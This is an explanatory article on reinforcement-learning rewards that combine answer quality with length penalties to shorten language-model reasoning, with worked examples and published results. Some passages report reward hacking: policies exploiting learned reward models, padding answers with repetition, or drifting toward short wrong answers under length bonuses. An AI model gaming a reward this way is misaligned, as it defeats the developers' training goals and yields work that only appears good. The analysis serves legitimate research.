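# Combining learned rewards with length penalties to shorten AI reasoning without losing accuracy

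## Why reasoning chains grow long and what a combined reward is

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought or reasoning chain, before it gives an answer. It writes the chain one token at a time. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. Every token takes computing time, so the length of the chain largely determines the price of an answer and the wait for it. A chain of 8,000 tokens is about 6,000 words, and a hard competition problem can easily lead to a longer one.

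Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, reasoning chains often grow far longer than the problem needs. Developers usually address this with a combined reward, which adds a hand-designed length term to the answer's score.

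### Groups, rewards and advantages

The model in training goes by the name "policy", because it acts as a rule for producing responses. For each prompt the policy samples several responses, which together form a group, and the training algorithm compares them with each other. The standard algorithm of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well a response ought to do. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's average reward as the yardstick. For a response with reward R:

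A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

A is the response's advantage. A positive advantage makes the response's tokens more likely after the update, and a negative one makes them less likely. Every token in the response gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to a third re-check. Because the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with the others to the same prompt, developers usually run GRPO with many samples per prompt, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). DeepSeekMath used 64 samples per prompt.

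For example, in a group of four responses, A, B and C reach the right answer at different lengths, and D is short and wrong. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Response | Answer | Tokens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 2,000 | 1 | +0.577 |
| B | right | 4,000 | 1 | +0.577 |
| C | right | 8,000 | 1 | +0.577 |
| D | wrong | 1,000 | 0 | −1.732 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 ≈ 0.58 and D has −0.75 / 0.433 ≈ −1.73. (This uses the population standard deviation. Software that divides by n − 1 gets +0.5 and −1.5.) C has the same advantage as A even though it used four times as many tokens. If D had also been right, all four rewards would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero, so the group would contribute nothing to the update.

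### Where the quality score comes from

The ones and zeros above come from a verifier, a fixed program that marks an answer right or wrong. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its first widely known reasoning model, the model puts its final answer to a maths problem in a set format so that a rule can check it. For programming problems, a compiler runs the code against test cases.

No such program exists for an essay or a piece of advice, so developers train a second model, called a learned reward model, to score the response. The common type outputs a single number (a scalar) and learns from preference pairs, each made up of two responses with a label for the better one. DeepSeek built 66,000 such pairs for its helpfulness reward model. It had an older model judge each pair four times with the order shuffled, and kept only pairs with a clear gap in score. It also matched the lengths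 of preferred and rejected responses to limit length bias. DeepSeek trained a separate safety reward model on individual responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

A generative reward model writes out a judgement before it gives a score. For example, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, described in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), first generates the principles it will apply. Its output also grew longer under reinforcement learning, mostly on reasoning questions and hardly at all on chat, so using this type of judge adds to the total number of tokens generated.

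DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO, scored maths solutions with a learned reward model. A year later, DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning because, in its experience, they led to reward hacking in large-scale training, where the policy finds responses that score well without being good. It used preference-based rewards only for general prompts, and only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second stage of reinforcement learning.

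Most work on shortening reasoning uses a verifier. Researchers use learned rewards when answers can't be checked mechanically. *Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical recipe as training against a verifier with response length coupled directly to the reward. The evidence on overthinking is also skewed toward checkable tasks, since nearly all of it comes from mathematics.

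### Why length grows when only correctness counts

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that DeepSeek trained with rule-based rewards alone, is the standard example of reasoning growing longer during training. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training, and its responses lengthened steadily. When DeepSeek doubled the cap on response length late in the run, from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, accuracy and length both jumped. DeepSeek takes the growth as a sign of better reasoning, with more reflection and more alternative approaches. Better reasoning surely explains some of the growth, but it is unclear how much, and several groups have proposed causes unrelated to what a problem needs.

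In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) model a reasoning chain as a sequence of steps. At each step, the policy can attempt progress (which succeeds with some probability p), idle by re-checking or rephrasing, or stop and answer. The answer is right if the policy has collected K successes by the time it stops. They claim that under a reward for correctness alone, no policy with a finite expected length is optimal, because one more attempt can only help.

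The theorem as they state it is too strong. A policy that could tell when it had reached K successes would stop there, after K/p attempts on average, with a certain reward and nothing to gain from going on. Their result needs a policy that cannot tell whether it is done. What survives is weaker and still useful: a reward that ignores length never pays for stopping, and a policy in any doubt does better to continue. (The model also leaves out the possibility that further reasoning talks the policy out of a right answer.)

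Credit assignment also contributes to longer reasoning chains. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) follows a 4-billion-parameter model through GRPO training with rewards for correctness and format only. The researchers located the first sentence in each response that contained the verified answer, then counted the words associated with checking before and after it. Both counts rose during training, as did accuracy. This would be expected when all tokens in a response share one advantage, because the redundant checks at the end of a successful response are reinforced as much as the steps that found the answer.

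The way GRPO calculates its loss also contributes to the growth. The original version averages the loss over the tokens of each response, which means dividing by the response's length. D's advantage of −1.732, spread over 1,000 tokens, comes to about −0.0017 per token. A wrong response of 8,000 tokens with the same advantage would get about −0.0002. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this as a bias toward long wrong answers, with a matching bias toward short right ones. Its remedy, Dr. GRPO, removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this kept length from growing uncontrollably and made wrong responses much shorter, at similar accuracy. Responses still lengthened as the reward rose, so dividing by length explains only part of the growth.

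Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, dispute that derivation because a longer response also adds terms to the sum being divided, but they reach the same conclusion about the direction of the effect. For GRPO, they argue that when the advantage is negative, the update lowers the loss by making the token that ends a response less likely. They also ran PPO on four olympiad problems that the model never solved, so every response received a reward of −0.5. The responses still grew longer as the loss fell.

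It is unclear how much this matters under GRPO. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) agrees that high accuracy pushes responses to be shorter and low accuracy longer, but considers the effect minor in GRPO because positive and negative contributions roughly balance within a step. It finds the bias more serious in GSPO, a related algorithm that uses the likelihood of whole responses.

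None of these accounts covers problems the model already solves every time, where all advantages are zero. Wu and colleagues tracked those problems and found that responses to them also grew longer, on both training and test questions, under reinforcement learning and under imitation of worked examples. Words such as "wait" and "however" became more frequent on both easy and hard problems. They explain this as spillover, in which the policy learns to hesitate and re-check on hard problems, where it helps, and carries the habit over to easy ones because the same weights serve both. The evidence is a correlation between the frequency of these words and response length, but the explanation fits the zero-advantage case, unlike the others.

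Reasoning chains do not always grow during training. When Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, applied ordinary GRPO to models that already wrote long responses, the responses got shorter. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's average response fell from 4,882 tokens to 3,907, while its accuracy rose from 83.2% to 83.6%. A likely reason is that training capped responses at about 8,200 tokens. A chain that reaches the cap before its answer gets no reward, so under a tight cap, a reward for correctness also acts as a crude length penalty.

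### How much of a chain is surplus

The study by Huang and colleagues, at Beihang University and ByteDance, also has one of the more direct measurements of overthinking. They split each response into steps at the line breaks, found the step where the correct answer first appears, and divided its position by the total number of steps. A ratio of 1 means the model stopped as soon as it had the answer. In their example, the model reached the answer after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452, nearly half the response. Across three models on MATH-500, more than half of the correct responses continued past the step where the correct answer first appeared. DeepScaleR, which had more reinforcement learning, and Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, did not do substantially better than the small distilled model.

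The ratio may count useful steps as waste, because the first appearance of the right number could be a guess that the rest of the chain goes on to justify. Zhai and colleagues test more directly which steps the model needs. They cut a correct chain after each step in turn, force the model to answer at each cut, and record the earliest point at which the forced answer is right. They count everything after that point as redundant. For four models on two benchmarks, MATH-500 and the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the redundant share of steps ranged from 61% to 93%. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the median chain needed only its first step.

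A model that needs only one step may have been able to answer with almost no visible reasoning, so that last figure partly reflects easy or familiar problems. When an outside model (GPT-4o mini) read the same truncated chains, the redundant share fell to between 31% and 60%. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the share differed by nearly 60 percentage points between its own reading and GPT-4o mini's. The number of steps needed also rose with difficulty. For DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, it grew from 1.6 at the easiest level to 19 at the hardest. Even at the hardest level, between 46% and 85% of steps were redundant when the models read their own chains. The exact share depends heavily on which model reads the chain, but it was large in every version of the test.

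*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024), an early study of "overthinking", found that wasted reasoning was worst on the simplest problems.

A second line of evidence comes from comparing length with accuracy. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that accuracy fell steadily with length across 960 responses to AIME 2024 problems, and treats this as confirmation that the extra computation is largely unproductive. Fatemi and colleagues found that one small model's wrong answers on MATH-500 averaged 11,519 tokens, while its right answers averaged 3,518. But hard problems produce both long chains and wrong answers, so neither result shows that length caused the errors. Comparing responses to the same problem removes the effect of difficulty. Huang and colleagues cite such a comparison by Shrivastava and colleagues, which found that among AIME 2025 problems with both right and wrong answers, the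 longer response was more likely to be the wrong one in 72% of cases. Even in this comparison, a chain may have run long because the reasoning had already gone wrong.

Developers most need to know whether a model can already produce shorter correct chains. Huang and colleagues tested this with a search procedure that was the precursor of their method SAGE. It follows several partial chains at once, keeps those to which the model assigns the highest average probability, and accepts a chain as soon as the model's end-of-thinking marker is among the likely next tokens. On 100 MATH-500 problems, the procedure raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84% to 92% and cut its output from 3,419 tokens to 2,609, with no further training. Much of the accuracy gain is probably due to the test's 10,000-token limit, which cuts off long chains. With a limit three times as high, the same model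 scores 91.6% on the full benchmark by ordinary sampling. The reduction in length is more informative, because it shows that the model can produce short correct chains that ordinary sampling often misses.

### The combined reward

If the reward for correctness puts no price on tokens, something else has to. The general form is

reward = quality + weight × length term

The quality term is the score from a verifier or a learned reward model. The length term falls as the response gets longer, and developers may write it as a penalty on long responses or a bonus for short ones. The weight sets how much quality training trades for a given reduction in tokens. Zhai and colleagues recommend the simplest version, the reward for correctness minus a constant λ times the length.

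Terms of this sort are called auxiliary rewards, and they had other uses before length. DeepSeek-R1's chains tended to mix languages, so DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language. Its comparison runs showed that this slightly lowered performance, which DeepSeek accepted in exchange for readable text. A length term involves a similar tradeoff, possibly a worse one. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) warns that naively mixing a length penalty with a correctness reward often lowers performance.

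The aim is to use fewer tokens at the same final accuracy, meaning the share of problems whose final answer is right. "The same" should be read strictly, because small losses are easily left out when results are retold. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution*, a press account of the SAGE work, reports that Qwen3-8B's responses on AIME 2025 halved from 18,342 tokens to 9,183 without any loss of accuracy, but the table in the paper shows accuracy falling from 67.3% to 66.0%. That drop is small compared with the savings in tokens, and may be within the noise on a 30-problem exam.

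In the group of four, a good combined reward would rank A above B and B above C, an order that correctness alone cannot produce. It would also have to rank D last, even though D is the shortest response.

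## Formulas for the length term

A length term can penalize every token, compare a response's length with the others in its group, set a maximum length, or hold the response to a length stated in the prompt. The table shows the scores for the group of four responses under seven versions of the term. Some of the constants come from published training runs, and others are illustrative.

| Length term | A (right, 2,000 tokens) | B (right, 4,000) | C (right, 8,000) | D (wrong, 1,000) |
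|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Min–max, weight 1 | 1.357 | 1.071 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sigmoid, α = 0.4 | 0.898 | 0.827 | 0.683 | 0 |
| Cosine, limit 14,336 | 1.95 | 1.82 | 1.41 | −9.88 |
| Soft cap, limit 8,192 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | −1 |
| Exact target, 4,000 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Maximum target, 4,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The first four versions rank the responses in the order A, B, C, D, as a good combined reward should, but they do so in different ways and fail on different groups.

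### A price per token

The linear penalty charges the same price, λ, for every token:

reward = correctness − λ × tokens

At λ = 0.0001, the penalty for 10,000 tokens equals the reward for a right answer. Another 1,000 tokens of reasoning are therefore worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a right answer by at least ten percentage points. A developer who pays by the token can sensibly build this trade-off into the reward.

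Using the same penalty per token for every problem can make the policy better off giving up on problems that need long solutions. If a problem takes 15,000 tokens to solve and λ = 0.0001, a correct solution earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while a wrong guess of 100 tokens earns −0.01. Within a group, a right answer also scores below a wrong one whenever it is more than 1/λ tokens longer. C is 7,000 tokens longer than D, so any λ above about 0.00014 puts C last.

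GRPO reduces this effect slightly. It subtracts the group's average reward, which removes any length penalty that all the responses share, so if every response to a problem takes 15,000 tokens, none is penalized for its length. But differences in length between responses still matter, and on hard problems they can be thousands of tokens.

### Length relative to the group

The report *Kimi k1.5* (2025), by the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, avoids a fixed price. Its length term places each response between the shortest and the longest in its group:

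length term = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A right answer receives this number, which ranges from +0.5 to −0.5. A wrong answer receives it only if the number is negative, so a short wrong answer gets no bonus and a long one receives a penalty. If all the responses have the same length, the term is zero. The team then multiplies the term by a weight and adds it to the correctness reward.

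In the running example, D is the shortest response and C is the longest, 7,000 tokens longer than D. A is 1,000 tokens longer than D, so its bonus is 0.5 − 1,000/7,000 = 0.357. D would have received the full +0.5 if its answer had been right. At weight 1, a right answer scores at least 0.5 and a wrong one at most 0. Right answers score higher than wrong ones at any weight below 2.

The weakness is that the shortest and longest responses alone set the scale. If C had been 50,000 tokens long, the gap between A and B would have shrunk from 0.286 to 0.041, and the update would have treated them almost the same. Groups with no correct answer are also a problem, because their rewards differ only by length and the policy learns to give short wrong answers.

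The Kimi team found that the penalty could slow the early part of training, so they began with ordinary reinforcement learning and added the penalty later. They also used it in a final phase, with a much lower cap on length, to make a short-reasoning version of the model. The short version scored 60.8 on AIME 2024, against 77.5 for the long one. The team combined several techniques to make the short version, so it is unclear how much of the drop the length term caused.

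Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, compare each right answer with the other right answers only:

reward = correctness × (1 − α × σ(z)), where z = (length − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the lengths of the correct answers to the same prompt. σ is the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, is the most reward a correct answer can lose.

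A, B and C have a mean length of 4,667 tokens and a standard deviation of 2,494. A is therefore 1.07 standard deviations below the mean, its σ is 0.256, and it loses 0.4 × 0.256 ≈ 0.10. D has no influence on the scale and scores 0. A response of 50,000 tokens could still distort the mean and the standard deviation, but it could not lose more than α itself. (Arora and Zanette contrast their method with Kimi's, which they say appears to have no tunable parameter. The weight in Kimi's reward is one.)

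Arora and Zanette prove that maximising this reward preserves accuracy in an idealised setting, because every right answer scores more than every wrong one. If a model can assign any probability to any response, and every prompt has at least one right response, the policy that maximises the reward is always right. The proof assumes unlimited training and flexibility, so it is little help in predicting the result of a short run on a small model, and accuracy fell in Arora and Zanette's own experiments.

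The standardisation also breaks down when there are few right answers. If there is only one, the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined, so the software needs a fallback. If there are two, z is always −1 for the shorter and +1 for the longer, whether they differ by ten tokens or ten thousand.

### Absolute against relative length

The two approaches differ most when a training set mixes easy and hard problems. For example, an easy problem might have right answers of 500, 700 and 900 tokens, and a hard one 10,000, 14,000 and 18,000. The linear penalty at λ = 0.0001 gives rewards of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.91 on the easy problem, and 0, −0.4 and −0.8 on the hard one. Kimi's term gives 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 on both problems, and the sigmoid at α = 0.4 gives 0.91, 0.80 and 0.69 on both.

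The absolute penalty therefore takes more reward away on hard problems because they need longer responses, and no single λ suits both easy and hard problems. One of the models that Arora and Zanette started from averaged 676 tokens on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and 16,067 on AIME 2024. A λ of 0.0001 would subtract an average of about 0.07 from the reward on GSM8K and 1.6 on AIME 2024.

Relative length has the opposite fault, because it keeps rewarding shorter answers even when there is nothing left to cut. Suppose training has already removed all the surplus, and the right answers to a problem are now 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 tokens long. The linear penalty separates them by 0.002, so it has almost no effect (unless the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, which scales small differences back up). Kimi's term still gives them 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5.

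Shortening eventually stops because responses that are too short to be correct lose their reward, but this happens late. Under the sigmoid at α = 0.4, a correct response of average length scores 0.8, and one that is a standard deviation shorter scores 0.892. Shortening by that much therefore raises the expected reward as long as the probability of being correct falls by less than about 10% of its value. At α = 0.1, the threshold is 2.4%. The mean length also falls as responses get shorter, so the policy has the same incentive to shorten again from a lower starting point.

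### Arora and Zanette's results

Arora and Zanette trained the 1.5B and 7B versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, which had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 and had not been through reinforcement learning themselves. They used 3,200 maths problems with numerical answers and eight responses per problem. The runs lasted only 100 steps, or about 20 hours on four to eight GPUs. They did not divide advantages by the standard deviation because doing so in an early test made both length and accuracy drop sharply.

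They repeated the training with five values of α, including zero. Each cell below gives the average number of tokens and the accuracy.

| Model | α | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | untrained | 1,626 / 92.6% | 4,044 / 93.3% | 13,173 / 55.7% |
| 7B | 0 | 1,346 / 93.6% | 3,340 / 92.7% | 11,725 / 53.7% |
| 7B | 0.05 | 943 / 92.7% | 3,259 / 92.3% | 10,768 / 56.0% |
| 7B | 0.1 | 813 / 91.7% | 2,824 / 92.1% | 10,893 / 51.3% |
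| 7B | 0.2 | 249 / 88.9% | 1,978 / 88.3% | 9,209 / 53.3% |
| 7B | 0.4 | 106 / 82.3% | 1,719 / 83.3% | 9,832 / 51.3% |
| 1.5B | untrained | 676 / 76.3% | 5,310 / 84.7% | 16,067 / 32.0% |
| 1.5B | 0 | 1,283 / 85.8% | 3,469 / 85.3% | 13,097 / 29.7% |
| 1.5B | 0.05 | 774 / 85.2% | 2,818 / 82.7% | 9,399 / 31.7% |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | 688 / 83.2% | 2,692 / 81.9% | 11,570 / 32.0% |
| 1.5B | 0.2 | 296 / 79.5% | 2,350 / 82.9% | 10,429 / 28.3% |
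| 1.5B | 0.4 | 151 / 68.9% | 1,716 / 73.0% | 8,879 / 26.3% |

The paper's best-known result is that the 7B model trained at α = 0.1 used 30% fewer tokens on MATH-500 than the untrained model, with a loss of about one point of accuracy. Training without a length penalty (α = 0) already cut tokens by 17%, so more than half of the saving came from reinforcement learning itself. Compared with the α = 0 run, the penalty cut tokens by 15% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, which is still a good trade. Arora and Zanette suggest that length fell without a penalty either because the models had never been through reinforcement learning or because the training problems were too easy.

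The 7B model loses accuracy quickly as α rises above 0.1. On MATH-500, α = 0.2 used 41% fewer tokens than α = 0 and lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Raising α to 0.4 increased the token savings only to 49%, but increased the accuracy loss to 9.4 points. At α = 0.4, the smaller model's responses shortened rapidly early in training, and Arora and Zanette think the model probably had no time to adapt.

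The 1.5B model's results are less orderly. On MATH-500, it scored slightly higher and used fewer tokens at α = 0.2 than at 0.1. On GSM8K, training without a penalty nearly doubled its response length and added 9.5 points. Training at α = 0.1 kept 6.9 of those points, which is probably the best result in the table, even though responses stayed almost exactly as long as before training.

Outputs shortened most on easy problems. At α = 0.1, the 7B model's outputs were 40% shorter on GSM8K, 15% shorter on MATH-500 and 7% shorter on AIME. The formula applies the same pressure to easy and hard problems, so the difference must come from how much the model could cut and still answer correctly. In one example, the 7B model before this training took more than a page to add 1 and 1, going through number lines, Boolean algebra and Roman numerals. After training at α = 0.4, it used three sentences of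 reasoning.

The AIME column covers only 30 problems with ten attempts at each, so chance alone could produce differences of two or three points. Its token counts fall overall, though not in step with α.

These results come from small models of early 2025 and are best read as the start of a line of work. Several methods from 2026 keep the general idea but change the training around the length term. Judging by their titles, *LACONIC* (2026) treats length as a constraint on training, *QLPO* (2026) changes how responses are sampled, and Wu and colleagues truncate outliers dynamically. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) examines which length to aim for.

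### The cosine reward

Kimi's term penalises long wrong answers and the sigmoid ignores them. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, pay for them. They had trained two models with a plain reward for right answers and watched the chains grow until they overran the 16,000-token context window, at which point accuracy collapsed. Their remedy was a reward that changes smoothly with length:

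reward = r_end + ½ × (r_start − r_end) × (1 + cos(π × length / limit))

Here r_start is the reward at length zero and r_end is the reward at the limit. The paper's printed formula swaps the two, which contradicts its own definitions. As length grows, the reward falls from 2 to 1 for right answers and rises from −10 to 0 for wrong ones. A response that reaches the limit gets −10 whatever it contains.

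With a limit of 14,336 tokens, D scores −9.88. It would have scored −4.09, almost six points higher, if it had been a wrong answer of 8,000 tokens. C would score only about half a point higher if it were as short as A. The formula is meant to make the policy think for longer when it is unlikely to be right.

Yeo and colleagues describe the effect as a kind of trained risk aversion. The reward for a very short answer is about 2 if it is right and −10 if it is wrong, so the expected reward is positive only if the policy is more than 83% likely to be right. When they lowered the reward for right answers relative to wrong ones, chains got longer, as this reasoning predicts.

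The cosine reward stabilised length and accuracy in training and improved results on several benchmarks, but it is a poor tool for shortening reasoning. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical reasoning model trained with this reward, describes responses that gradually grew longer. The reward encourages length most strongly where accuracy is low. With enough training, the policy in Yeo and colleagues' experiments padded its answers to hard questions with repetition, which they countered with a separate penalty. The score also drops abruptly at the length limit, from about −0.01 for a wrong answer of 14,000 tokens to −10 for one of 14,336.

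### Caps on length

The cap on response length in a training run already acts as a crude penalty that applies only when a response reaches the cap. It is attractive because it needs no formula or weight, but it gives the policy no training signal as responses approach the cap.

*DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on an open training system, treats this as a source of noise, because sound reasoning gets a bad score only for being long. The researchers first tried leaving cut-off responses out of the update altogether. On AIME 2024, this raised a 32-billion-parameter model from 30 to 36 points. It also removed the penalty for overrunning, so they later added a gradual one, which they call soft overlong punishment:

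- no penalty up to (limit − margin)
- a penalty that grows in a straight line from 0 to −1 across the margin
- a penalty of −1 beyond the limit

*DAPO* used a limit of 20,480 tokens and a margin of 4,096, so the penalty started at 16,384. Before the penalty, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so a right answer at the limit scores 0 and still beats any wrong one. None of the four responses in the running example comes near 16,384 tokens, so the table uses a limit of 8,192 and a margin of 2,048. C is then 1,856 tokens into the margin and loses 0.906, while A and B tie.

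Adding the soft penalty raised the AIME score from 38 to 41. The researchers added their changes one after another, so the three-point gain may partly depend on the order. They designed the penalty to stabilize training and improve accuracy, and it does not discourage unnecessary reasoning below the threshold. To shorten ordinary responses, a developer would have to lower the limit until it affects them, and the limit would then have the same problem with hard questions as the linear penalty.

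A cap can also work without training, by cutting off the model's output during use. Arora and Zanette tested this as a baseline. Cutting off the untrained 7B model at 8,000 tokens gave 88.6% accuracy on MATH-500 with an average of 3,321 tokens, while the model trained at α = 0.1 reached 92.1% with an average of 2,824. On AIME, a 12,000-token cut-off gave 48.0% with an average of 8,911 tokens, while the model trained at α = 0.2 reached 53.3% with 9,209. So training with the penalty makes the model finish its reasoning sooner, which truncation does not do.

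Imitation was a worse substitute. When they fine-tuned the 7B model on its own shortest right answers, AIME accuracy fell from 55.7% to 20.0%.

### Target lengths in the prompt

All the terms so far build one preference about length into the model. Arora and Zanette can offer different tradeoffs only by training a separate model for each α, and they note that α does not determine any particular length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, instead put the length in the prompt. They appended an instruction to think for a given number of tokens to every training problem, drew the number at random between 100 and 4,000, and rewarded the model for obeying it:

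reward = correctness − α × |target − length|

With α = 0.0003, a response that misses its target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3. If the target is 4,000 tokens, B hits it exactly and scores 1, while A finishes too early and drops to 0.4. This version, L1-Exact, therefore rewards the model for padding. A right answer scores below a wrong answer of the requested length only if it misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens. That could rarely happen in training, where targets and responses were both limited to about 4,000 tokens, but the same α would be far too large for chains of 20,000 tokens.

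A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a ceiling:

reward = correctness × clip(α × (target − length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1. A right answer exactly at the target scores 0.5, shorter ones score more, and slightly longer ones still score more than a wrong answer. If α is again 0.0003, the reward reaches its maximum at 1,667 tokens under the target and falls to zero at 1,667 over. C is right but exceeds the target by 4,000 tokens, so it scores no better than D.

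Aggarwal and Welleck trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 700 steps with the exact version and another 120 with the maximum version. On maths problems, average length came within about 3% of the target. Outside maths the error was 20% to 40%, mostly when the prompt specified long reasoning for questions that didn't need it. They compared the target with the average length over a whole dataset, so responses that are too long cancel out those that are too short, and individual responses may be off by much more than 3%.

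L1-Exact came within about one percentage point of the accuracy of the same model trained without length targets, and L1-Max matched it. That comparison model was also trained with a 4,000-token limit, so the comparison is a fair test of the reward but weaker evidence that accuracy was preserved. The original model, trained with a 24,000-token limit, was still more accurate. Aggarwal and Welleck expect that training with a longer context window would close that gap.

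The stronger result is at short lengths. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 was 20 to 25 points more accurate than S1, an earlier method that controls length by cutting the model off when it reaches the budget or inserting the word "Wait" to make it continue. With about 720 tokens per problem, L1-Max averaged 46.2% across four maths benchmarks, compared with 41.0% for a non-reasoning model of the same size that used slightly more tokens. Training a model to work within a budget evidently makes its short reasoning more accurate than cutting it off does.

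### Selectable effort settings

The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Korean company Naver used both of L1's rewards in a larger system. Naver replaced the random targets with five fixed budgets, doubling from 1,024 tokens to 16,384. Naver trained the model for about 300 steps with the exact version to teach it to follow a budget, then for about 100 steps with the maximum version to shorten responses where possible.

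A small set of budgets is close to the effort settings offered by 2026 models. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, comes in three sizes with roughly five or six settings each. For the user, these settings work like L1's prompt, since one model gives a longer or shorter chain on request.

A token target is a number that a program can check, and L1's reward enforces it on every problem, however easy. An effort setting such as "low" or "high" is looser and lets the model spend 300 tokens on one question and 10,000 on another. A developer could train these settings with L1's method by tying each one to a token budget. A developer could also tie each one to a penalty weight, with a large λ or α for "low" and a small one for "high", so that the prompt sets the tradeoff between accuracy and length and the model chooses the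 length. The settings alone don't show which method a company uses, if it uses either. Some settings also change more than length. According to Raschka, GPT-5.6's "Ultra" works at a similar effort level to "Max" and gains speed by using four subagents.

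## Adding, gating and multiplying the two rewards

After choosing a length formula, a developer must decide how to combine it with the quality reward. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2025) fits most published methods into the form quality + weight × length term by letting the weight depend on the response. In a plain sum, the weight is the same for every response, while in a gated reward it is zero when the answer is wrong. Multiplying the quality reward by a length factor also fits this form if the quality term is zero and the length term contains the whole product.

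The table applies these rules to the group of four responses. The first three rows use the same price, 0.0002 per token.

| Joining rule | A (right, 2,000 tokens) | B (right, 4,000) | C (right, 8,000) | D (wrong, 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum: correctness − 0.0002 × tokens | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Gate: the same penalty, on right answers only | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Product: correctness × e^(−0.0002 × tokens) | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0 |
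| Gated bonus: +0.5 if right and within 4,096 tokens | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

Only the product and the gated bonus keep C above D.

### When a short wrong answer beats a long right one

Let v be the value of being right, meaning the gap between the quality scores of a right and a wrong answer. In a plain sum with a linear penalty, a right answer scores v − λ × L_right and a wrong one scores −λ × L_wrong. The wrong answer therefore wins when

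λ × (L_right − L_wrong) > v

A short wrong answer scores higher than a longer right one when the penalty on the extra tokens exceeds the value of being right. With v = 1, C falls below D when the penalty exceeds 1/7,000 per token. At 0.0002 per token, C scores 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and D scores 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. B falls below D only when the penalty exceeds 1/3,000 per token, and A only when it exceeds 1/1,000, so as the penalty rises, the longest right answers fall below D first.

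Only the ratio of λ to v matters. Liu, Zhou and colleagues give +1 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one, so v is 1.5. With those scores and λ at 0.0002, C would still get −0.6, but D would get −0.7 and rank just below C.

A developer can rule out the reversal by keeping the largest possible penalty below v. With a cap of 32,768 tokens, λ would have to be below about 0.00003. A would then beat B by only 0.06, so a λ small enough to prevent the reversal also penalizes length only weakly.

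Even a reward that ranks every right answer above every wrong one can push the policy toward short wrong answers, because the policy can't simply choose to be right. Suppose long reasoning solves a problem with probability p, short reasoning solves it with probability q, and a short response earns a bonus of w. In a plain sum, short reasoning has the higher expected reward when

q + w > p, or equivalently w > p − q

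On a hard problem, long reasoning might succeed with probability p = 0.2 and short reasoning with probability q = 0.1. If the bonus for a short response is w = 0.5, a long right answer scores 1 and a short wrong one scores 0.5, so the ranking is correct. But short reasoning earns 0.6 on average and long reasoning earns 0.2, so the policy gets more reward by switching to short reasoning, even though this halves its chance of success.

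In *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a pattern that fits this when they rewarded models for correctness and, separately, for staying within 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the maximum length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the length weight lowered from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5. Under GRPO, the share of AIME responses over the limit shifted by only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points. It rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

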